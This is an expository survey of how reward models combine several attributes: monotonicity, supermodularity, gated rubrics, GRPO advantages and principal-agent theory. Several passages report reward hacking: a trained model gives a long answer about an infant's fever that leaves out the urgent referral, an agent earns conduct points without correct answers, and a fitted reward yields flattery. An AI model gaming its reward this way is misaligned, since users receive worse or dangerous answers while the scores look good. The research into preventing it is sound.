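# Structural constraints on reward models that score several attributes: monotonicity, supermodularity and their effects

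## How a reward model scores several attributes at once

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Training then adjusts the AI system so that its responses score higher. Some reward models are neural networks that developers fit to people's choices. Others are ordinary language models instructed to act as a judge.

A reward model usually has to judge several attributes of an output. An attribute is one judged aspect with a stated direction, such as accuracy (more accurate is better) or length (shorter is better). A good answer to a medical question, for example, is accurate, safe, clear and no longer than it needs to be. Training needs a single number, so a function called the combination rule combines the attributes into one reward. The simplest is an additive rule, a weighted sum in which the amount each attribute adds doesn't depend on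 the others. Designers can also require a rule to have a mathematical property, such as monotonicity (roughly, improving one attribute never lowers the reward) or supermodularity (roughly, having one attribute never reduces what another adds).

### Learning a score from comparisons

Most learned reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's own answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one,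 and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects choices to scores. For two responses y and z to the same prompt, with scores r(y) and r(z),

P(y preferred to z) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, in practice by maximising the average logarithm of this probability over the dataset. The scorer is typically a pretrained language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with a "head" that produces one number. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of features (4,096 numbers in Meta's LLaMA 7B), and a linear head takes a weighted sum of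 them. If the features are held fixed, fitting the model is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 101, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two pairs. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the probabilities unchanged. A cooking answer that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a legal answer that scores 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects, and should not read the raw score as an absolute utility.

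A preference label also does not record which attributes decided the comparison. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which is more accurate, more cautious and much longer, and any of these differences could have been the reason.

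### Three designs

The first design learns one score from overall preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million comparisons using only the Bradley–Terry objective. Attributes were used in preparing the data: a language model listed the qualities a user would want for each pair, and human annotators in the first stage used such lists to judge the responses. But the finished reward model returns a single number, without separate scores for each attribute. It still has a combination rule, because its score depends in some way on qualities such as accuracy and tone, but that rule is implicit in the network's weights, and finding its shape requires probing the model. The paper also gives some reason to doubt that more elaborate structure will help much. Among reward models built on Google's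 Gemma-2-27B, every variant with a modified loss function did worse on average than the original, though the paper limits this claim to that series.

A second design scores each attribute separately. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good questions about research papers, puts a small head for each objective on top of a frozen language model and fits the heads to human annotations. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a hybrid with one head for overall preference and several for attributes that all take the same features as input.

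Separate scores still have to be combined, usually with weights. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, score a chatbot's answers for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and describe each user by three non-negative weights that add up to one. A user with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 cares five times as much about harmlessness as about humour. The method infers the weights from the user's choices between pairs of answers, using the same sigmoid as Bradley–Terry and an extra factor for how consistently the user chooses. The designers fix the rule as a weighted sum, so the data determine only the weights. *Pragma-VL* (2026), on safety and helpfulness in models that take images as well as text, includes a design that leaves more to the data. The developers first train one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then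 freeze both and train a final head, the "metavoter", to combine their scores. If the metavoter is nonlinear, training can produce a combining rule whose shape the developers did not choose.

The third design is the rubric, a checklist written for the particular prompt. Each item is a criterion, one checkable requirement, and a language model acting as judge goes through the response criterion by criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for medical and scientific questions. With c = 1 for a criterion that the response meets and c = 0 for one that it fails, the reward for k criteria is the normalised weighted sum

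r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable across prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by category: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Pitfalls are worded positively ("avoids misinformation"), so avoiding the error adds to the score.

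Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age calls for urgent medical assessment. A reward model with those weights scores two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care (essential) | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains how to take the temperature (important) | 0.7 | not met | met |
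| Suggests feeding more often (optional) | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Suggests light clothing (optional) | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids recommending aspirin (pitfall) | 0.9 | met | met |
| Reward | 3.2 in total | 1.9 / 3.2 = 0.59 | 2.2 / 3.2 = 0.69 |

The long answer wins, without the one piece of advice that the parent needed.

The short answer still scores lower under two other versions of the formula, which give undesirable behaviour a negative weight. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a response gets credit for avoiding the behaviour, which is equivalent to the positive wording above. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, instead subtracts points when the behaviour occurs, divides by the positive weights alone and sets any negative score to zero. Under that version, the short answer gets 0.43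 and the other gets 0.57.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the entire checklist and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. They call this implicit aggregation, as opposed to the explicit aggregation of the formula. It gave their best results overall, though the weighted sum is easier to inspect. The judge combines the criteria internally, much as the network does in the Skywork models. Most rubric work still uses the sum, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes linear aggregation as the default. It also catalogues nonlinear variants, such as replacing each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability of a yes. These variants transform the individual scores but still add them up.

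### What training does with the number

Developers use the finished reward in a few standard ways, which depend on different features of it. The simplest is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses, scores them and keeps the top one. It leaves the language model unchanged and depends only on how the reward ranks the responses. Classic RLHF instead trains the model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, the penalty is there because reward models are imperfect, and a model that drifts freely may exploit their weaknesses instead of improving. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual method in rubric training, samples a group of responses to one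 prompt (16 in the work of Gunjal and colleagues) and compares them with each other. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Subtracting the average removes any constant that all the rewards share, so the constant that Bradley–Terry leaves open does not affect the advantages.

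### Reward hacking and compensation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the intended quality stays the same or falls. Compensation means making up for failure on one attribute by doing better on others, which an additive rule always allows. The long answer about the baby loses 1.0 for the missing referral but makes up for it by gaining 1.3 for advice on thermometers, feeding and clothes.

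Suppose GRPO samples a group of four answers, three like the short answer and one like the long one. The long answer's advantage is +1.73 and each short answer's is −0.58, so training pushes the model towards leaving out the referral. The advantages would be the same if the long answer were ahead by only a hundredth of a point, because the size of the lead cancels out of the calculation. If training continues in this direction, compensation becomes reward hacking. Something close to this happened with a real model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The model, trained on a weighted sum, replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two criteria that physicians had written for the case.

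Compensation and reward hacking are distinct, though. Compensation is a property of the combination rule, and people often want it. A user who likes jokes may accept a slightly less thorough answer that is funnier, and the weights that Oh and colleagues estimate are meant to capture such trade-offs. Reward hacking can occur without compensation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the example of raters who cannot reliably tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one. A reward model fitted to their choices overweights pleasing the user, and training against it yields flattery. Their main argument is that optimisation draws effort away from attributes that the reward does not measure at all. Coverage, the share of what matters that the reward measures, therefore limits what any combination rule can do. For example,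 if no criterion mentions the referral, no way of combining the other criteria will protect it.

### Using tools well, and using them well together

The same trade occurs in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training one, describes a reward that is a weighted sum of five terms. One term rewards a correct answer, and the others reward good conduct, such as grounding claims in what the tools returned and avoiding redundant calls. The agent got the grounding points whether or not its answer was right. Because looking like a good agent is often easier than being right, the agent could trade correctness for conduct under this sum.

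Agents add a further difficulty, because they can use each tool well and still combine the tools badly. An assistant that searches for flights and writes to a calendar may run every search correctly and create only valid entries, yet the traveller can still miss the plane because the assistant copied the departure time in the wrong time zone. Wang and Huang build this into their model as an axiom. With T tools, there are at least T + α·T(T − 1)/2 aspects of quality to get right, one for each tool and one for each pair that interacts, where α is the fraction of pairs that do. The aspect for an interacting pair is whether the agent passes the first tool's output properly to the second, and in the right order. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so if a fifth of them interact, there are at least 19 aspects to get right. This bound is an assumption, and the value of α in any real system is unknown.

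*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on agent failures, reports that agents which get most individual tool calls right, or satisfy most of the separate constraints on a plan, often fail the whole task. Good scores on single function calls do not predict success on tasks that take many turns. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robots. Researchers first tested skills such as grasping from tidy starting positions, close to where a successful demonstration would begin, and then had an agent chain the same trained skills into household tasks. Skills that did well alone became unreliable in the chain, where each one starts from whatever state the last one left behind. The two tests used different definitions of success, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both ran the same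 trained models, and a model that scored highly in isolation still stalled in the chain.

A reward for combinations of capabilities can address this by measuring the handover as a separate attribute. It can also keep its existing attributes and change how they combine, so that good conduct counts for little unless the result is right. *StructReward* (2026) takes the second approach for models that reason over images and text. Its reward gives 0.10 for correct formatting, 0.25 for a correct final answer and 0.75 for reasoning steps that match a reference solution, plus a small bonus for consistency. The steps count only if the final answer is correct, a rule known as a gate. Ignoring the bonus, a well-formatted response with a wrong answer and perfect-looking steps receives 0.10, while one with a right answer and no matching steps receives 0.35. Without the gate, the same weights would give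 the first response 0.85 and the second 0.35. The gate therefore reverses the ranking without measuring anything new. This does not show that the gate would produce a better system after thousands of training steps, when the judge makes mistakes and the model can learn to raise its score without improving its answers. Given the same attributes, does the shape of the combination rule matter in training?

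## Monotonicity, supermodularity and related properties defined

Answering that question requires a precise way to describe a rule's shape, and economists developed most of one while studying consumer goods. Coffee and sugar are complements, because sugar is worth more to someone who has coffee. Coffee and tea are substitutes, because someone who has one gains less from the other. Supermodularity is the formal version of complements, and submodularity is the formal version of substitutes. Both apply to the attributes of a response, as long as each attribute has a stated direction.

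### Definitions on a grid of attribute levels

A response has n attributes, each with finitely many levels, such as 0 or 1 for a pass-or-fail criterion or 0 to 4 for a graded one. The response's scores form a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The possible lists form a grid, and the combination rule R gives each point of the grid a reward. The notation x ≥ y means that x is at least as high as y on every attribute.

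R is monotone in attributes if x ≥ y implies R(x) ≥ R(y). It is strictly monotone if the reward actually rises whenever at least one attribute rises and none falls. (Monotonicity in data is a separate property, about how a learned score changes when developers add a comparison that favours an output.)

Supermodularity needs two operations on lists. The join x∨y takes the higher of the two scores on each attribute, and the meet x∧y takes the lower. For x = (3, 1) and y = (2, 4), the join is (3, 4) and the meet is (2, 1). In the standard definition, which Sarver (2023) sets out in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, R is supermodular if every x and y satisfy

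R(x∨y) + R(x∧y) ≥ R(x) + R(y).

R is submodular if the reverse inequality always holds. If x ≥ y, then the join is x and the meet is y, so the two sides are equal. The inequality therefore constrains R only when each response scores higher than the other on some attribute. This can't happen with a single attribute, so every single-attribute rule is both supermodular and submodular.

A rule for several attributes is both supermodular and submodular if the two sides of the inequality are equal for every x and y. R is then a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), and is called additive across attributes. The additive rule, a weighted sum, is the special case in which every fᵢ is linear.

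For two pass-or-fail attributes A and B, with everything else fixed, the lattice inequality comes down to the sign of the second difference:

D = R(both) − R(A only) − R(B only) + R(neither).

Regrouping the terms gives D = [R(both) − R(B only)] − [R(A only) − R(neither)], which is the amount A adds when B is present minus the amount it adds when B is absent. In the gated reward from *StructReward*, let A be a correct final answer and B a full set of matching reasoning steps. Without the small bonus, a well-formatted response earns 0.10 with neither, 0.35 with only the answer, 0.10 with only the steps, and 1.10 with both. D is therefore 0.75, which is the weight that the gate controls.

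R is supermodular if the second difference is nonnegative for every pair of attributes, between neighbouring levels and at every setting of the other attributes. To see why, consider the meet x∧y. One set of improvements leads from there to x, and another set, to different attributes, leads to y. Making the first set of improvements from y instead leads to x∨y. Each step then adds at least as much to R as it did on the way from x∧y to x, because y is higher on the other attributes and no second difference is negative. Adding up the steps gives R(x∨y) − R(y) ≥ R(x) − R(x∧y), which is the definition rearranged. The check can still be large. Ten pass-or-fail criteria form 45 pairs, and for each pair the other eight criteria have 256 possible settings, so there are 11,520 second differences to compute.

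For pass-or-fail items, computer scientists usually define the same property in terms of sets. *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (Deo-Campo Vuong, Dughmi and colleagues, 2023) calls a function supermodular if an item adds at least as much to a larger set as to any smaller set inside it. Its example is an office building that must meet a standards code, where the architects' work contributes almost nothing without the engineers' work, and vice versa.

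If scores vary continuously and R is smooth, cross-derivatives can replace second differences. R is supermodular exactly when ∂²R/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of different attributes, and submodular exactly when they are all ≤ 0.

### Concavity and convexity are different properties

The cross-derivative test puts no condition on ∂²R/∂xᵢ², the way returns to a single attribute change as that attribute rises. Concavity does. A concave function has diminishing returns along every straight line, and a convex one has increasing returns. People use "diminishing returns" for both concavity and submodularity, which invites confusion, because the two can occur separately. For non-negative scores a and b, all four combinations exist:

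- min(a, b) is concave and supermodular.
- √(a + b) is concave and submodular.
- (a + b)² is convex and supermodular.
- max(a, b) is convex and submodular.

The product ab of two scores a and b is supermodular but neither concave nor convex. It curves upward along the line b = a, where it equals a², and downward along the line b = 1 − a, where it equals a(1 − a).

The difference matters most for rewards in which each attribute saturates separately, such as √a + √b. Each attribute has diminishing returns, but neither affects what the other adds, so the second difference is zero. Such a reward can still favour balance. With scores from 0 to 4, a plain sum gives (4, 0) and (2, 2) the same reward, while the sum of square roots gives them 2 and 2.83. A preference for balanced responses is therefore not evidence of supermodularity. With pass-or-fail criteria this effect disappears, because a function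 of a single verdict takes only two values, so applying a curve to it only changes that criterion's weight.

### How common rules classify

The table gives each rule's value for two pass-or-fail attributes. The classifications hold for any number of attributes and levels if the weights are non-negative. For the product, the scores must also be non-negative.

| Rule | Neither, A, B, both | Second difference | Class |
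|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, a + b | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | Supermodular and submodular |
| Product, ab | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | Supermodular |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | Supermodular |
| Maximum | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | Submodular |
| Concave function of a sum, √(a + b) | 0, 1, 1, 1.41 | −0.59 | Submodular |
| Sum of separately saturating terms, √a + √b | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | Supermodular and submodular |
| Sum clipped at a ceiling of 1.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | −0.5 | Submodular |
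| Sum with a floor, max(0, a + b − 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | Supermodular |

On each attribute, the join takes the higher of the two scores in x and y, and the meet takes the lower. Any sum of separate functions of each attribute therefore has the same total on both sides of the inequality. This includes the weighted sum and sums of separately saturating terms, such as the log-sigmoid terms used in some training experiments.

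Raising one score by d increases the product of all the scores by d times the product of the others, and that increase cannot shrink as the others rise, provided all scores are non-negative. With three scores, the cross-derivative of the product with respect to the first two is the third score, so a negative third score makes the first two substitutes.

To see that the minimum is supermodular, let p be the lowest score in x and q the lowest in y. The lowest score in the meet is the smaller of p and q. Every score in the join is at least as high as both p and q, so the lowest score in the join is at least the larger of them. The lowest scores in the meet and the join therefore add up to at least p + q, as supermodularity requires. By the symmetric argument, the maximum is submodular.

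For functions of a sum, Sarver gives students a useful inequality as a hint. If g is concave, adding a fixed amount to its argument raises g by less when the argument starts higher. Having B raises the starting point, so A adds less. A ceiling is a concave function, and a response that has reached it gains nothing from further attributes. For a convex g, the inequality reverses. The medical-rubric formula that sets negative totals to zero is convex in the total, so by this argument it is supermodular once the criteria are worded so that passing is good, although *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not describe it that way. A rule with both a floor and a ceiling, or a sigmoid of the total, is in general neither supermodular nor submodular, because it is convex at the bottom and concave at the top.

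A conjunctive rule is a product of pass-or-fail verdicts, so it is supermodular. A gate multiplies a score by a verdict, and if that score is non-negative, monotone and additive, the result is also supermodular. A weighted sum of supermodular rules is supermodular when the weights are non-negative, because the inequalities add. The *StructReward* rule, again without the bonus, is therefore supermodular, since it is a weighted sum plus a gated term, though the paper does not use the word "supermodular".

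A reward that counts pairs is also supermodular. For a set of nodes in a network, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues count the links with both ends in the set and divide by the number of possible links in the whole network. For an agent with ten tools in which every pair interacts, this reward would add 1/45 for each pair in which both tools work, so the fifth working tool would add 4/45 and the tenth 9/45. Decision theorists also use more flexible rules such as Choquet integrals, which Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) recommend in *RIGA* for representing synergies between objectives.

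### The direction of each attribute

Suppose the reward is the product of "helpful" and "complies with rule j", each scored 1 for pass and 0 for fail. The second difference is +1. If the second attribute is instead recorded as "violates rule j", and every response keeps the same reward, the four values are 0 (neither), 1 (helpful only), 0 (violates only) and 0 (both). The second difference is then −1.

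Game theorists use this reversal deliberately. *Strategic complementarity in games*, a survey by Vives and Vravosinos (2024), describes how relabelling one player's strategy s as −s turns a two-player game of strategic substitutes into a supermodular one. Reversing both attributes restores the original sign, so the second difference for "unhelpful" and "violates rule j" is +1 again.

Reversing one of two attributes can turn a submodular reward into a supermodular one, but this does not always work with more attributes. Three attributes form three pairs, and reversing one attribute flips the sign of the second difference for the two pairs that include it. If all three second differences are negative, as in a concave function of a total, no set of reversals can make them all positive, because each reversal leaves an odd number of negative signs. If the reward is a product of three good attributes,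 reversing one leaves one pair of complements and two pairs of substitutes, so the reward is neither supermodular nor submodular in the new attributes. A claim that a reward is supermodular therefore means little until the direction of each attribute is specified. Scoring each attribute so that higher is better removes the ambiguity, and monotonicity also requires it.

### The scale of the reward

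Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the sign of every second difference unchanged. A nonlinear increasing transformation can reverse the sign, even though it preserves the ranking of responses. The product ab and its logarithm, log a + log b, rank responses with positive scores identically, but the product is supermodular and the logarithm is additive across attributes.

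Suppose a reward model scores explanations of a scientific idea on two attributes, a worked example and a diagram. An explanation scores 0.2 with neither, 1.0 with only the example, 0.9 with only the diagram and 1.3 with both. The second difference is 1.3 − 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.4, so the attributes are substitutes. The example adds 0.8 on its own and 0.4 when the diagram is already there.

RLHF with a KL penalty, however, produces probabilities that depend on an exponential of the reward. For one prompt, let π₀ be the starting model's distribution over responses and β the constant that multiplies the KL divergence. The distribution that maximises the average reward minus the penalty is

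π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that, for any distribution π, the average reward minus the penalty equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the ideal result of training multiplies each response's original probability by a weight proportional to exp(r/β).

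| Explanation contains | Reward r | exp(r/β) at β = 1 | exp(r/β) at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| Example only | 1.0 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Diagram only | 0.9 | 2.46 | 6.05 |
| Both | 1.3 | 3.67 | 13.46 |
| Second difference | −0.4 | −0.29 | +1.52 |

At β = 0.5, adding the example raises the weight by 5.9 without the diagram and by 7.4 with it. The reward is submodular as a score but supermodular in its effect on probabilities. The interaction changes sign at about β = 0.68, so weakening the penalty below that value turns the example and the diagram from substitutes into complements on this scale.

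Both numbers are valid measures of the interaction. The ratio again shows the diminishing pattern, since the example multiplies an explanation's weight by 5.0 without the diagram but by only 2.2 with it. A statement about whether two attributes reinforce each other therefore has to name the quantity: score, probability or ratio of probabilities. For a monotone reward, however, the reversal goes only one way. If a score is both monotone and supermodular, its exponential is also supermodular, because the exponential function is increasing and convex and so magnifies the larger gain.

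If one model gives both features half the time and neither the other half, and a second model gives only the example half the time and only the diagram otherwise, their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.95. The gap of −0.2 is half the second difference of the score. Under a supermodular reward, the first model's average would be at least as high as the second's.

### What rankings alone can reveal

Preference data often consist of rankings, which do not fix the scale of the reward. In *Supermodularity and preferences*, Chambers and Echenique (2009) worked out what supermodularity implies when only the order is known. One consequence is that every strictly monotone ranking on a finite grid agrees with some supermodular reward, which they had already proved in a working paper, *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (2006).

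To prove this, let u be any score that produces the ranking. For any positive constant k, exp(k·u) ranks responses in the same order. If neither of x and y is at least as high as the other on every attribute, their join is strictly better than both, so u(x∨y) exceeds the larger of u(x) and u(y). The grid is finite, so there is a smallest such gap, d > 0. If k is at least (log 2)/d, the value of exp(k·u) at the join is at least twice the larger of its values at x and y, and therefore at least their sum. Its value at the meet is positive, so adding that to the value at the join preserves the inequality, and exp(k·u) is supermodular. The same argument with −exp(−k·u) shows that the ranking also agrees with a submodular reward.

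In *Infinite Supermodularity and Preferences*, Chateauneuf, Vergopoulos and Zhang prove a stronger result by construction. Any strictly monotone ranking on a finite grid can come from a sum of non-negative bonuses, one attached to each point of the grid. A response receives the bonus at every point it equals or exceeds, so each bonus is conjunctive, requiring a minimum level on several attributes at once. For the explanations, a bonus of 2 for the example, 1 for the diagram and 1 more for having both gives the values 0, 2, 1 and 4 (for neither, example, diagram and both). These values keep the order of the original scores but have a second difference of +1. A ranking generated by a submodular reward can therefore also come from a rule that adds extra reward for combinations.

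Ties are more informative. Suppose evaluators rank an explanation with feature A, feature B or both above one with neither, but rank the first three equally. Chambers and Echenique show that no supermodular reward can produce this pattern. The second difference equals R(neither) − R(A only), which is negative on every scale. With a gate, the sign is reversed. If reasoning steps make no difference when the final answer is wrong but raise a response's rank when it is right, the second difference is positive on every scale, so no additive or submodular reward can reproduce the ranking.

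The ordinal property in these cases is quasisupermodularity, which comes from Milgrom and Shannon's *Monotone Comparative Statics* (1994). It requires, for every x and y, that if x is at least as good as x∧y, then x∨y is at least as good as y, and that if x is strictly better than x∧y, then x∨y is strictly better than y. A set of improvements that helps when the other attributes are low must still help when they are high, but the size of the benefit doesn't matter. Every strictly monotone ranking is quasisupermodular, because improvements always help. Chambers and Echenique show that a monotone ranking, with or without ties, fits a supermodular reward exactly when it is quasisupermodular. Without monotonicity, quasisupermodularity is the weaker condition, and they reproduce Milgrom and Shannon's example of a quasisupermodular ranking, on a grid with two levels of one attribute and four of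 another, that fits no supermodular reward.

A ranking can still rule out additivity. Suppose evaluators prefer A alone to B alone, but prefer B with C to A with C. A sum of separate terms cannot produce that reversal, because C would add the same amount to both options. But if the ranking is strictly monotone, it fits both a supermodular reward and a submodular one, so it shows that the attributes interact but not in which direction.

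Choice frequencies can supply the missing direction, but only under an assumption about how scores determine choices. Under Bradley–Terry, the scores above imply that people prefer the explanation with both features to the one with only the diagram 60% of the time, and prefer the example alone to neither 69% of the time. The example wins less often when both explanations have the diagram, which indicates a negative second difference. The sign is the same under any rule in which the probability of choosing a response rises with its lead in score and depends on nothing else.

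Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, dispute that assumption. People would almost always choose a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with it, and accurate health advice over dangerous advice. Because both frequencies would be near 100%, the two improvements would look equally large, although the second matters far more. Real datasets also tend to have only one comparison per pair of responses, so a fitted model has to infer each pair's frequency from other pairs. More generally, they prove that no algorithm that receives only better-or-worse judgements can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

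Their remedy is to ask how much an improvement is worth. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labellers stated how much they would pay to move from one response to the other. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the improvement was valued at 6.34. Moving to a more formal answer about the nuclear family was valued at 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than one trained on choices. The comparison somewhat favours the first model, because its training labels were of the same kind as the test labels. The amounts were also hypothetical, since no one actually paid. But such data could measure a second difference directly, by subtracting what the worked example is worth without the diagram from what it is worth with it, though the result would still depend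 on using money as the scale.

### Which uses depend on order and which on scale

Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of responses, so replacing a reward with its logarithm or exponential does not change which response is selected. It also does not change accuracy on held-out comparisons, which measures how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly. If a supermodular reward model does better than another on either measure, the two models must rank some responses differently.

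The size of the score differences matters once training subtracts something else from the reward. Suppose the developers add a length penalty that subtracts 0.6 for the worked example. With the original scores, the example is worth including only if there is no diagram, since it adds 0.8 without one and 0.4 with one. With the scores 0, 2, 1 and 4, which rank the explanations identically, the example adds 2 without the diagram and 3 with it, so under a penalty of 2.5 it is worth including only if there is a diagram. Sarver proves the general result for two variables: the best choice of one never falls as the other rises, at every price and for every set of available choices, exactly when the function's second difference is never negative. The KL penalty has a similar effect, as the exponential weights show, and so does averaging across prompts when a model must give up quality on one prompt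 to gain it on another.

GRPO falls in between. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, leaves its advantages unchanged. If a group contains only two distinct rewards, as in the example of the baby with a fever, the advantages depend only on the ranking and the number of responses at each reward. With more distinct rewards, they also depend on the relative spacing. For a group with one explanation of each kind, the original scores give advantages of −1.61 for neither, +0.12 for the diagram, +0.37 for the example and +1.12 for both. Replacing each score r with exp(2r) preserves the ranking but changes the advantages to −1.31, −0.25, +0.07 and +1.49. Training then makes explanations with only a diagram less likely instead of more likely.

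## Theory of how optimisation responds to the combination rule

A single GRPO update shifts probability among the sampled responses. Over thousands of updates, the combination rule also influences how a model with limited response length, computation and ability divides its effort among the attributes. Economists developed a theory of this problem for employees long before reward models existed. An employer (the "principal") wants several things from a worker (the "agent"), can measure only some of them, and must choose a pay formula, which corresponds to the combination rule.

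### Pay for several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Both effects are possible, because incentive pay changes how much people work and how they divide their attention.

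Let t₁ be effort on the measured task and t₂ effort on the unmeasured one. The benefit to the principal is B(t₁, t₂), the private cost to the agent is C(t₁, t₂), and subscripts on B and C denote derivatives. If measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks don't interact in the teacher's cost (C₁₂ = 0), the best rate is 1. If effort on test material makes other teaching harder, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the rate falls to 0.5. It falls to zero as the tasks become perfect substitutes for the teacher. If work on one task makes the other easier, with C₁₂ = −0.5, the rate rises to 1.5. The formula assumes that teachers put some effort into the unmeasured task without extra pay.

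Complementarity in what the principal values is central to another of their results, although the cross-derivative of B does not appear in this formula. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without some attention to detail. The contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are divided between the two. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to spend all the hours on finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. The best linear contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus.

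If the principal can observe success on each task, it can also pay for combinations of successes. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study activities that are substitutes for the agent and complements for the principal. They find that the best pay scheme must make the agent treat the activities as complements, with large rewards only for success on several of them, which is close to a conjunctive rule. The best scheme is also typically nonmonotone, so a designer who insists on monotonicity may lose some of the scheme's benefit.

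*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects this literature to reward design. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee every case, drafting and enforcement are expensive, and courts can't verify everything. Reward designers face similar problems, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also argue that an AI system's goals can conflict with people's, as an employee's can with an employer's, even though designers choose the system's goal. Once training has begun with a reward that differs from what people want, the system may increase that reward at their expense.

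### Effort on attributes that the reward omits

Wang and Huang apply the employment model directly to AI. An output has N attributes, of which the evaluation covers K, with K less than N. The AI divides a budget of effort among them. Effort eᵢ on attribute i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and the true value of the output is the weighted sum of the qualities with weights wᵢ. Four of their axioms state that quality has several attributes, evaluation is incomplete, behaviour responds to evaluation, and resources are finite. A further assumption is that the AI behaves as if it were maximising

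w̃₁g₁(e₁) + … + w̃ₙgₙ(eₙ), with n = N,

where w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured attribute and w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one. Here rᵢ is the positive weight that the reward gives to attribute i. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to a version of the true goal that the AI has internalised.

The "distortion index" of attribute i is Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ. It equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured attribute and is higher for every measured one. The main proof is by contradiction. When the AI divides its effort optimally, the last unit of effort brings the same weighted return on every attribute that receives any, since otherwise moving some effort would help. The same is true of the ideal division under the true weights. Suppose the AI gives an unmeasured attribute more than the ideal amount. Because this attribute has the lowest index,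 returns can be equal only if every other attribute also gets more than its ideal amount, which would exceed the budget. So the AI never gives an unmeasured attribute more than the ideal amount, and it gives less whenever both divisions put some effort into every attribute.

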